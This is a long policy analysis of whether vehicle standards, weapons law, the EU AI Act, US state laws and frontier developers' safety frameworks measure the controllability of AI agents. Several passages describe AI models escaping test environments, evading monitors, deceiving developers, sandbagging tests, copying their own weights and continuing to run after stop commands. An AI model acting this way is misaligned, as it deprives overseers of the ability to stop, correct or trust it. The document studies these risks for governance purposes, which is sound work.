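ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software error. A car can also be dangerous when everything works as designed, for example if its camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, applied the ISO 26262 method to automated lane centring at all five levels of automation but left out such perception failures, which it said need additional work. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers them. ISO 26262's restriction to malfunctions matters for AI agents because their most worrying failures mostly occur without one. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face had no defective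 part for an engineer to replace.

A bigger difficulty arises when nobody is driving. At automation level 3, the person in the driver's seat no longer has to watch the road and only takes over on request. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, controllability generally rises to C3 from that level on, because the occupant may be unable to control the car. They might be blind or never have learned to drive. Since nearly every hazard then gets the same controllability rating, the rating no longer helps to tell hazards apart.

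Shinde and colleagues, half of whom work for the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, propose two additions to the standard for driverless cars. The more important one is transferability, the car's ability to switch from its main driving system to a fallback that brings it to a safe state in time. For example, a truck whose main computer fails might pull over onto the hard shoulder. Engineers would measure how quickly the fallback starts, how often it succeeds and whether the vehicle stops where it should. The other is predictability, how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the car will do before they have to react.

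Transferability would have four classes, T0 to T3, modelled on C0 to C3. To claim a class for its vehicle, a manufacturer would have to state the operating conditions, the type of fault, the manoeuvre and the time limit, and report the success rate with its statistical uncertainty. The scheme also compares what the fallback is designed to do with what tests show it can achieve in a given scene. For example, a truck designed to pull over gets a worse class where the shoulder is blocked.

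The proposal is only a supplement for standards bodies to consider, and its pass marks still need to be calibrated for each type of vehicle and situation. But it keeps the useful part of controllability, the probability of avoiding harm within a limited time, and replaces the driver's reaction with a mechanism that engineers can test by injecting faults.

### Override in UN vehicle rules

Binding law on cars has applied controllability only to vehicles with a driver. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, describes advanced steering assistance as a system the driver can override at any time by deliberate action. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers more capable systems that steer and control speed together while the driver remains responsible. A manufacturer needs an authority's approval for each type of vehicle with such a system. The original version of the regulation, since amended,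 defines controllability as the likelihood that people can still avoid harm once a dangerous situation has arisen.

It requires that the driver be able to switch the system off at any time. Turning the steering wheel must override the system's steering, and the force needed may not exceed 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. If the driver brakes harder than the system does, the system must stop controlling the speed and may not resume until the driver takes a separate action.

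The controllability requirement is much more general. The manufacturer must design the system so that its actions remain controllable for the driver, including when it fails, reaches its limits or is switching off. The design must account for the driver's reaction time. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve this, for example by limiting the steering output or monitoring the driver.

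UNECE also explains why the two requirements differ. If a provision begins "the system shall", a system that fails the test does not comply. Controllability comes under "the system shall be designed to", a phrase used for requirements that performance tests cannot fully verify, so the authority also has to assess the design. If it finds a shortcoming, the manufacturer can still try to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions.

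Besides reading documents, the authority simulates a failure in at least one part of the system, checks situations in which the driver has to cope with the system's limits, and conducts or witnesses drives on a track and in traffic. The regulation measures the force needed to override the system in newtons, but leaves controllability in general to expert assessment. A law on AI could likewise set a fixed test for stopping a system and leave the rest to expert judgement.

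The regulation also tests the operator. Above 10 km/h, the car must warn drivers who take their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds, although it may wait up to five seconds longer if they are watching the road. It must also warn them if they look away for five seconds. If they ignore the warnings, the car eventually stops safely on its own. The introduction notes that the monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road while thinking of something else, and that people supervise less as systems improve. Experts on AI agents have reported the same decline in supervision.

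Better systems also create pressure to loosen these conditions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an April 2026 proposal that would let systems operate without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. This may well be reasonable if the systems monitor drivers' eyes well enough. But it changes what the driver is doing, so earlier evidence that drivers could intervene in time is no longer enough to show that they still can.

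### China's "secure and controllable" technology

China adopted the term "controllable" before working out how to score it. In 2014 its banking regulator told banks to increase their use of "secure and controllable" information technology. Detailed guidelines included demands for suppliers' source code. Foreign business groups objected that the rules were intrusive and favoured Chinese suppliers, and the authorities suspended them in 2015. The National Security Law of the same year still calls for core technology and important information systems to be secure and controllable, but it doesn't specify how to assess whether they are.

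The concern behind the phrase was legitimate, because a bank loses some control over its business when its software supplier can read its data, shut down its systems remotely or stop delivering updates. But a foreign company could not reliably find out whether its product qualified, and officials who preferred a domestic product could use the phrase's vagueness to exclude it. Outsiders could hardly have checked whether this happened in a particular case.

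A national standard, GB/T 36630, followed in 2018. It set out indicators for scoring whether products are "secure and controllable", with separate parts for processors, operating systems, office software and general-purpose computers. A product meets that description if it protects customers' power over their data, their control of the product and their freedom to choose another one. The "T" means the standard is recommended and not binding by itself.

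Scoring made the term clearer, but the result depends heavily on who is supposed to be in control. The Chinese standard measures a customer's independence from the supplier. An AI model that a bank runs on its own computers could score well even if nobody at the bank could stop it quickly once it misbehaved, while a model that the developer can halt within seconds from abroad might score badly because the developer has that power. A law that used "controllable" without naming the controller would allow both readings, and governments would probably choose the one that suited their industrial policy.

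### Weapons whose effects cannot be limited

The law of war also uses controllability as a test. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. An infectious disease is the obvious example, because it keeps spreading regardless of what the people who released it want.

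Courts can apply this test when they have facts about the weapon. In May 1995, rebel Serb forces fired Orkan rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb. In its 2007 judgment against the Serb leader Milan Martić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the rocket could not hit specific targets from that distance. It could make this finding because it had evidence of how widely such rockets scatter. The judges didn't need to decide whether the Orkan was uncontrollable in every use, and it might have passed the test if fired from close range at a large military base.

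That judgment came twelve years after the attack. To prevent such attacks, the protocol also obliges states to examine in advance whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, so the review does not meet the requirement that outsiders be able to check the answer.

Since 2013, campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The US instead requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". These standards could lead to different conclusions about a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot. The crew decide when to switch it on, and they can switch it off. An official could call that appropriate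 judgement because someone assessed the situation beforehand. Whether it is meaningful control depends on whether control must extend to each shot, and on whether the crew have time to stop a mistaken one.

Engineers cannot build to the phrase, and inspectors cannot test for it, until negotiators fill in the details. Supporters can argue that this can happen later and that the phrase captures what matters across very different weapons. A person who approves every target on a screen within seconds makes the final decision, but may know almost nothing about the target. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed more concrete limits, including on the types of target, the duration and area of an attack, and the situations in which armed forces may use such weapons. It also called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. An inspector could check a limit on duration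 or area fairly easily, but would need a separate test for whether a weapon is "unpredictable".

Governments have not agreed on any of this. On 18 November 2026, during a UN conference in Geneva, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control. At the conference's midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the 128 parties to the convention could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They did decide on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and it is still undecided whether it will be binding (The Science Diplomat, November 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous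 weapons rules without committing to a treaty*).

The lack of an agreed definition only partly explains the delay. Russia has resisted binding rules and the US proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and a better definition would not necessarily change either government's position. But states that want to avoid commitments can do so more easily while it is unclear which weapons the commitments would cover.

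### What AI agents lack

The tests for aircraft and cars work because they specify who is operating the machine, what it is doing and which action counts as control. They can also rely on physics to predict how the machine will respond. Most of this is currently missing for AI agents, although a law could supply some of it.

Pilots and drivers hold licences, so regulators have a fair idea of what an average one can do. Running an AI agent requires no licence, and the operator might be a laboratory's on-call engineer or somebody at home with no technical training. A law could name the operator and set minimum qualifications, and it could require the system to check whether anyone is paying attention, as UN Regulation 171 does. The number of agents each person can run is a harder problem. A driver supervises one car, but one person can start hundreds of agents that together produce far more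 than anybody could read.

An aircraft's tasks are also easier to list than an agent's. The US rule names five phases of flight, and a carmaker declares the roads and speeds its system is designed for. An agent that can write and run code has no comparable list. Developers could declare permitted uses and seek approval only for those, which would suit an appointment-booking agent better than a general-purpose research agent. But a declaration means little if the system can leave its declared domain. Lane-centring systems don't try to do this, but OpenAI's models found a way out of their test environment.

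A measurable action is less of a problem. A tester can record how long an agent takes to halt after a stop command and how often the command works, just as vehicle inspectors measure the force needed to override the steering. The tester would have to decide what counts as halting, since ending a program doesn't recall the emails it has sent or end the copies it has started elsewhere. Correcting an agent is harder to measure than stopping it, because someone has to judge whether its new behaviour is what the operator wanted.

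The most serious gap is that AI has no equivalent of the physics behind aircraft testing, and legal drafting cannot close it. An aeroplane's response to its controls changes fairly smoothly with speed and weight, and engineers usually know which conditions are hardest, so the US rule can specify the critical engine and the critical build-up of ice. An aeroplane that passes under those conditions will very probably pass under easier ones. No theory identifies the hardest conditions for a language-model agent, and Anthropic's incidents suggest that a few sentences in a prompt may determine whether it passes or fails.

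No equation describes how a driver behaves, just as none describes an AI agent, so carmakers test how a sample of drivers responds to a fault. A regulator could test agents the same way, at much lower cost per run, because a computer can repeat a test thousands of times. However, the drivers don't know about the fault in advance, whereas a model may detect that it is being tested.

The tests also serve different purposes. The US aviation rule and UN Regulation 171 set conditions for approval, so a product either meets them or stays off the market. Only ISO 26262 uses controllability to sort cases into levels with different obligations, and its ratings are uninformative when no driver is watching. An agent that works unattended overnight is in much the same position as a driverless car. If a law rated such agents by how well a person could step in, almost all of them would fall into the worst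 class. To distinguish between them, the law would have to test the automatic safeguards around them, as Shinde and colleagues propose for driverless vehicles.

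## Do AI laws in force classify systems by controllability?

None of the main AI laws in the EU and the US classifies systems by how well people can control them, the way ISO 26262 classifies faults in cars. These laws mention control mostly in duties and incident triggers. They usually classify a system or its developer by the system's purpose, the computation used to train it, or the company's revenue, though the EU's law has a few partial exceptions.

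### The categories of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. It covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase that excludes very little. People often picture the Act as a pyramid, with prohibited practices at the top, followed by high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else at the bottom. Gil Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that this picture fails to provide a comprehensive classification. The layers overlap, since a high-risk system can also have transparency duties, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own categories outside the pyramid.

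| Category | What decides membership | Where human control comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | The practice, such as social scoring | Part of two prohibitions |
| High-risk systems (Article 6) | A safety role in a regulated product, or a use listed in Annex III | A duty to allow human oversight, and part of an exemption |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | What the system does, such as chatting with people | An exemption for text that people have reviewed |
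| General-purpose models | Training compute and the kind of output | – |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 51) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Loss of control is a risk to assess, and autonomy is one indicator in Annex XIII |

One of the prohibitions bars the police from using AI to predict, solely from a person's profile, that they will commit a crime. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts. The role of human judgement can therefore determine whether a use is banned.

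The EU added the other prohibition in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. It bans AI systems that providers sell for creating child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, it also bans systems that providers put on the market "without reasonable safety measures" against creating such material. Providers have had to comply since 2 December 2026.

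The Act can now treat two image generators with the same abilities differently because only one provider took reasonable steps to keep its product from making such images. This is probably the closest the Act comes to a controllability criterion, but it is narrow, since it concerns a single kind of output and the provider's control over it. A user who wants such images would have more control without the safeguards. The criterion also depends on the measures the provider took, and reasonable measures can fail. Even so, a legislator can evidently tie a category to someone's control over a system, provided it is clear what that party is supposed to prevent.

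The transparency duties depend on what a system does. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, and must mark generated images, audio, video and text as artificial. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to Mayer Brown, under the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines an AI agent must also disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting. People who deal with the agent then know whom to complain to, but that person may not know how to stop the agent.

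### Human oversight as a duty

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first is by being a product that already needs an outside body to assess its safety, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component", so a function that only assists users or improves performance doesn't automatically count if its failure would endanger nobody. The Act mostly leaves cars, aircraft and trains to the laws of their own sectors, including the rules on controllability for drivers and pilots, and the Omnibus moved machinery into the same group.

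The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border control. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because that use is on the list, whether a recruiter reads every application or none. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it cannot change the system's intended purpose or area of use.

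Once a system is classified as high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these requirements come close to the ISO/IEC definition of controllability, under which a controller can observe a system and intervene. A system that fails to meet them is still classified as high-risk, but its provider is breaking the law.

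This order makes sense because, if excellent oversight took a system out of the high-risk category, the provider would no longer have a legal duty to maintain that oversight. The provider could then drop it, which would make the system high-risk again. A law that treated controllable systems more lightly would have to require continued checks and apply the lighter treatment only while a system kept passing them.

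Control does matter when the European Commission decides which uses to add to or remove from the list in Annex III. Article 7 requires it to consider, among other things, how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override a decision that might do harm, as well as how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome.

These factors apply to a whole type of use. If systems that grade exams were generally hard to override, this would count in favour of listing them, and once they were listed, even a grading system with an excellent override would be high-risk. Classifying by type of use is cruder than testing each system, but it is much cheaper, and developers can read the list to find out whether their system is high-risk.

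### When the AI only assists a human decision

A provider can still get a listed system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, in particular because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. Article 6(3) recognises four such cases, which the Commission's draft illustrates with examples:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade that pupils are applying for.
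- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent marks, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by giving a benefits officer references to the relevant legal provisions.

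None of these helps if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, finances or performance at work.

The AI's influence on a human decision therefore affects the category. A program that files visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it also labels some of them "less useful", because it is then assessing the evidence for the officer. A program that recommends a specific decision remains high-risk even if an official has to approve each one. The draft states that a provider cannot exempt a system just by adding a requirement for human involvement.

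The third case goes furthest because the quality of the human review matters. The European Commission interprets "proper" review as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer should consider what the first assessor looked at as well as the system's output, and the system should explain the discrepancies it flags. An inspector could check this, for example by seeing whether reviewers ever disagree with the system. But the legal test is the system's intended purpose, so a provider with a sensible design could pass even if its customers' reviewers approve everything without reading it.

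Influence over a decision also differs from controllability. A bank may be able to switch off its credit-scoring program, but the program is still high-risk because its scores affect who gets a loan. A document sorter can qualify for the exemption even if its operators don't know how to stop it. The exemption protects people from decisions that no person has really made, which is a different problem from a system its operator can't control.

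The provider assesses the system itself and must register an exempt system in an EU database. This works reasonably well for determining a system's classification in advance, since providers know what they are building it to do. It works less well for outside verification, because the authorities can examine a provider's reasoning but start from the provider's description of the task.

### Agents and the draft guidelines

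Annex III fits systems with one job better than agents that can do many. Under the Commission's draft, several AI systems count as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about somebody. The draft explicitly extends this rule to agents that coordinate through linked actions. A developer therefore can't divide a recruitment agent into separate programs that read CVs, sort them and rank the candidates, and then claim an exemption for the first two. Only genuinely separable parts can still qualify for an exemption.

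The category of a general-purpose agent depends on how its provider describes it. If the manuals, contracts and advertisements present it as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent screening job applicants. Many general-purpose agents would probably be high-risk under this rule, however reliably they follow commands. An agent sold strictly for debugging software would normally fall outside Annex III, even if it had a record of continuing to run after stop commands.

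These guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and opened to comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance tools, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, apparently written before the consultation was extended, mentions no formal timetable. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

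The high-risk rules themselves do not apply yet either. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. One reason was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. There is therefore no official standard for testing compliance with the EU's most detailed requirement for human control over AI.

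### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Annex III mostly concerns decisions about people. The chapter on general-purpose models, which is already in force, deals with the risk that an AI system might escape human control. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or audio. Such a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

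The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, number of business users, and level of autonomy. Carey points out that the Act doesn't explain how to weigh these criteria. Only autonomy has much to do with control, and the connection is loose. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The Act doesn't make clear whether being easy to control could count as one.

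Once a model is in the category, its developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks. The voluntary Code of Practice names four risks that signatories must always examine: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, they must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, estimate how much their model poses, and go ahead only if that risk is acceptable. Signatories must also report certain incidents. For example, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an outside system.

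Under the Code, developers study loss of control in models that are already covered. A model that people could not shut down would be in the same category as a fully controllable one, although its developer would have far more trouble showing that the risk was acceptable. These duties would not apply to a model that was too small for the category and that the Commission hadn't designated.

Carey objects that this leaves the key decisions to companies. The Act gives little detail on what systemic risk consists of, so the Code and each developer's own risk management have to supply it. Developers helped draft the Code, and they carry out the evaluations. Carey expects them to favour risks they can quantify and model technically. The drafts of the Code lend some support to this expectation, since they moved fundamental rights risks from the mandatory list to a list of other risks for potential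 consideration.

The criticism is fair of the duties, but less so of the classification. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model knows that the Act presumes the model has systemic risk, and it can't redefine the threshold. It can, however, influence how much risk counts as acceptable. If controllability also decided the classification, developers would influence both the classification and the duties, unless someone else designed and ran the tests. Governments have some capacity to do this, as AISI's work shows, but they still need developers to grant access to unreleased models.

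Carey's other main objection is that the Act assigns systemic risk to models, whereas harm comes from systems, which combine a model with tools, permissions and an interface. A company that builds a system on somebody else's model has few duties unless the system is high-risk, even though it often chooses the tools and permissions that make an agent easier or harder to control. The duty to consider loss of control therefore falls on the model's developer, who may not know what a customer has allowed the agent to do.

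### How consistently people classify systems

Some evidence suggests that people have difficulty applying even a list of uses, which one might expect to be much easier to apply than a concept like controllability.

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) wrote eight short descriptions of AI systems and used them to test 16 people who worked in AI-related fields. Seven of the participants had a legal background. Four of the systems were obvious cases because the draft Act covered them, such as a spam filter and a system that identifies political protesters from a distance. The other four came from the literature on difficult cases, including a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going.

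Each participant assigned four of the systems to one of four risk classes each, using only the relevant articles, and then classified the other four using a decision tree that led them through up to 12 questions. The researchers rotated the cases so that every system came up equally often with and without the tree. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if people agree no more than by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

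| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Agreement, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement, difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Average time per case | 95.5 seconds | 103.1 seconds |

Without help, people misclassified about a third of the cases that were supposed to be obvious. Even participants with a legal background got only 71.4% of them right. The improvement with the tree amounted to 23 correct answers out of 32 instead of 21, and since everybody used the tree second, practice alone could explain it. On the difficult cases, agreement fell almost to chance.

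The tree may have caused some of the confusion. Its first question was whether a system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values", and people answered according to their own views. About half thought that a system for recognising patients' emotions would do no such harm because it was there to help them. The study also used a draft of the Act, and the final version has a more detailed Annex III, so the percentages don't transfer to the current law. But a controllability criterion written in words would contain the same kind of phrase that gave participants trouble, and people who disagree about what harm is "significant" are unlikely to agree on what control is "adequate".

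A newer study, *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), used the final Act. The researchers built a web tool with a decision tree and explanations of legal terms, and tried it with 78 practitioners at a company with over 100,000 employees. Eleven classified one of their own AI projects while the researchers watched, and the other 67 worked alone. Of those who worked alone, 21 reported difficulties with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether other EU laws required an outside assessment of their product. Answering it takes detailed knowledge of some 20 laws.

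The study didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it can't show that the final Act is easier to apply. In the observed sessions, people had trouble with the term "safety component" and even with "AI system". When asked about prohibited practices, several considered how someone might misuse their system rather than how it was intended to be used. They were least confident about systems with many functions or undecided features. This suggests that general-purpose agents will be hard to classify, since their functions are almost completely open-ended.

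A numerical test would avoid some of these problems. A tester can record whether an agent halted within ten seconds without interpreting "safety component". But practitioners would still have trouble with broad systems, because a tester also has to know which version of an agent to test, with which tools, and for which tasks.

### State laws on frontier models

US states have taken the lead on AI legislation. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois with its own act in 2026. SB 53 refers directly to loss of control, but does so in its definitions of risks and incidents.

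AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

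SB 53 doesn't define control in this sense, though it uses the word for corporate ownership in its definition of an affiliate. The "or" between developer and user is also a problem. If a user tricks a model into ignoring its developer's safeguards, and the model then does what the user wants, it has escaped the developer's control but not the user's. On a literal reading that might count as evasion, though it seems odd to say that the model did the evading.

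The law also defines four kinds of critical safety incident, which developers have to report:

- Somebody accesses, modifies or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

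The first three kinds require actual harm. The reports on the July 2026 incidents mention no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth could apply. It requires that the models deceived their developer, and getting through a badly configured barrier isn't necessarily deception. Even if it were, it would be unclear whether the exception for evaluations applies, because developers had designed the tests to elicit hacking but not an escape. A legislator who wants early warning of loss of control would have to set a lower trigger, such as unauthorised access to outside systems.

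Coverage depends on compute and revenue. The 10²⁶ threshold determines who counts as a frontier developer, and a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about new models. Only large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

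A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train is therefore a frontier model even if it always stops on command, while one that took half of 10²⁶ is not, even if it regularly fails to follow its operators' instructions. A company with $400 million in revenue doesn't have to explain how it manages its frontier models, even if they are as hard to control as those of a company that does. The revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies the paperwork and doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is.

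New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition of a safety incident. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The July 2026 intrusions might well have qualified. But agents constantly do things that nobody asked for, such as installing a program they need for a task, so developers would have had to decide repeatedly which of these actions were evidence of greater risk.

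Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version mostly follows California's. It has the same compute threshold and $500 million revenue threshold, but developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### An older American definition

Congress put human oversight into a definition of AI years before any of these laws. The defence authorisation act for 2019 lists five kinds of system that count as artificial intelligence. The first covers any system that works in changing, unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", as well as any system that gets better at its task by learning from data. Unlike in SB 53, the amount of human oversight helps determine whether a system falls within the definition.

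The phrase rarely makes a difference because the alternatives in the definition are so broad. A spam filter that learns from data is AI under this definition even if somebody checks every message it blocks. The phrase also refers to how much people actually supervise a system, which is weak evidence of whether they could stop it. If the phrase had been the only test, an agency could have taken a system out of the definition by assigning somebody to watch it.

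## Do frontier developers' capability thresholds measure controllability?

Lawmakers have left AI developers to set out much of the detail on loss of control in the risk frameworks that California's law and the EU's Code of Practice call for. METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had one.

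The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards. The thresholds mostly concern whether a model could undermine human control. The developer considers actual controllability later, when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough.

### From a listed ability to a safeguard

A developer sets a capability threshold by working backwards from a harm. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, each critical threshold is the minimal set of abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Google tests how close a model is to these thresholds, and sets earlier "alert thresholds" to flag models that might reach a critical threshold before their next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff examine it more closely and usually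 add safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights from theft, while others, such as monitoring, limit what the model does in use. Finally, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives unusually concrete numbers for one such process, on hacking. Testers first give the model simple exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, with ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise the rating is provisionally "high", and Meta won't deploy the model until it has run harder tests. One of these is an attack on a company-sized network with standard defences, and a single complete success without setting off an alert can be enough to confirm the rating. If the rating is confirmed, Meta deploys the model only when safeguards bring the risk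 down to moderate.

This is close to a rule in Kaplow's sense because it fixes the procedure and the pass mark in advance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish nothing as definite for loss of control.

### What the five frameworks measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its current form, version 3.4, on 8 July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from 28 May, Google's framework from 17 April, and the one from xAI (2026) from 30 June. Meta's is its second version. Each contains a phrase that comes close to controllability:

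| Developer | Closest wording | What the developer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" | Ability, combined with the system's access and how much people rely on it |
| OpenAI | Monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control" | Autonomy, and the ability to deceive and evade monitoring |
| Google | "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | The ability to understand its setting and get around basic oversight |
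| Meta | Humans lose the ability "to direct, modify, contain, or shut down AI systems" | Mainly the ability to recognise tests and monitors, and to adapt to them or disable them |
| xAI | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Tendencies, such as deceiving or flattering users |

OpenAI and xAI both define loss of control almost exactly as the EU Code does, but measure something else. OpenAI's definition concerns what people can no longer do, while its three tiers describe the model's abilities. In the lowest tier, a model can complete well-defined coding tasks and may subtly underperform in a test if told to. In the highest, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably catch it. No tier depends on whether staff can stop or correct the model. The tiers also combine several abilities, so it isn't obvious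 where a model belongs if it is excellent at evading monitors but mediocre at long projects. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for risks from AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google's threshold combines situational awareness (the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting) with stealth (the ability to circumvent basic oversight). A model that reaches this threshold gets periodic risk assessments, which also cover risky uses inside the company. But Google requires a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) only at its higher thresholds for automating AI research.

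Anthropic's list of "capability or usage" thresholds includes one on misalignment that takes the setting into account. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The same model could therefore meet the threshold when it helps train its successors at Anthropic but not when it answers a shop's customer enquiries. Taking the setting into account suits controllability, but under such a law, a developer couldn't be sure how its model would be classified before knowing how people would use it.

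Meta comes closest to measuring controllability itself. It looks at the failure of two means of control, its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model afterwards. It also promises to publish results from evaluations of "controllability" in a report with each release, and to test whether models behave as intended, including "acquiescence to shutdown". But the risk rating depends on whether a model could contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario, so a model could do badly on a shutdown test without Meta having to rate it as high-risk.

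### xAI's dishonesty score

xAI used to have a numerical criterion for loss of control. Under its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below 50%. The June 2026 framework contains no such number and doesn't mention MASK. xAI still measures deception and sycophancy, but the decision to release a model now rests on an overall judgement of the evidence. It refers to "risk tiers" for each type of risk without setting them out.

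MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral one, the model is probably lying rather than mistaken. This is somewhat relevant to control because operators will struggle to notice problems if they can't trust what a model tells them.

However, the score doesn't measure whether the model stops on command, or whether it would deceive its operators without pressure from a prompt. It can even favor the less controllable model, since an honest model that openly refuses to shut down would score better than one that is easy to direct but lies when its instructions push it to. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This seems right. The pass mark was also lenient, since a model could lie under pressure almost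 half the time and still pass.

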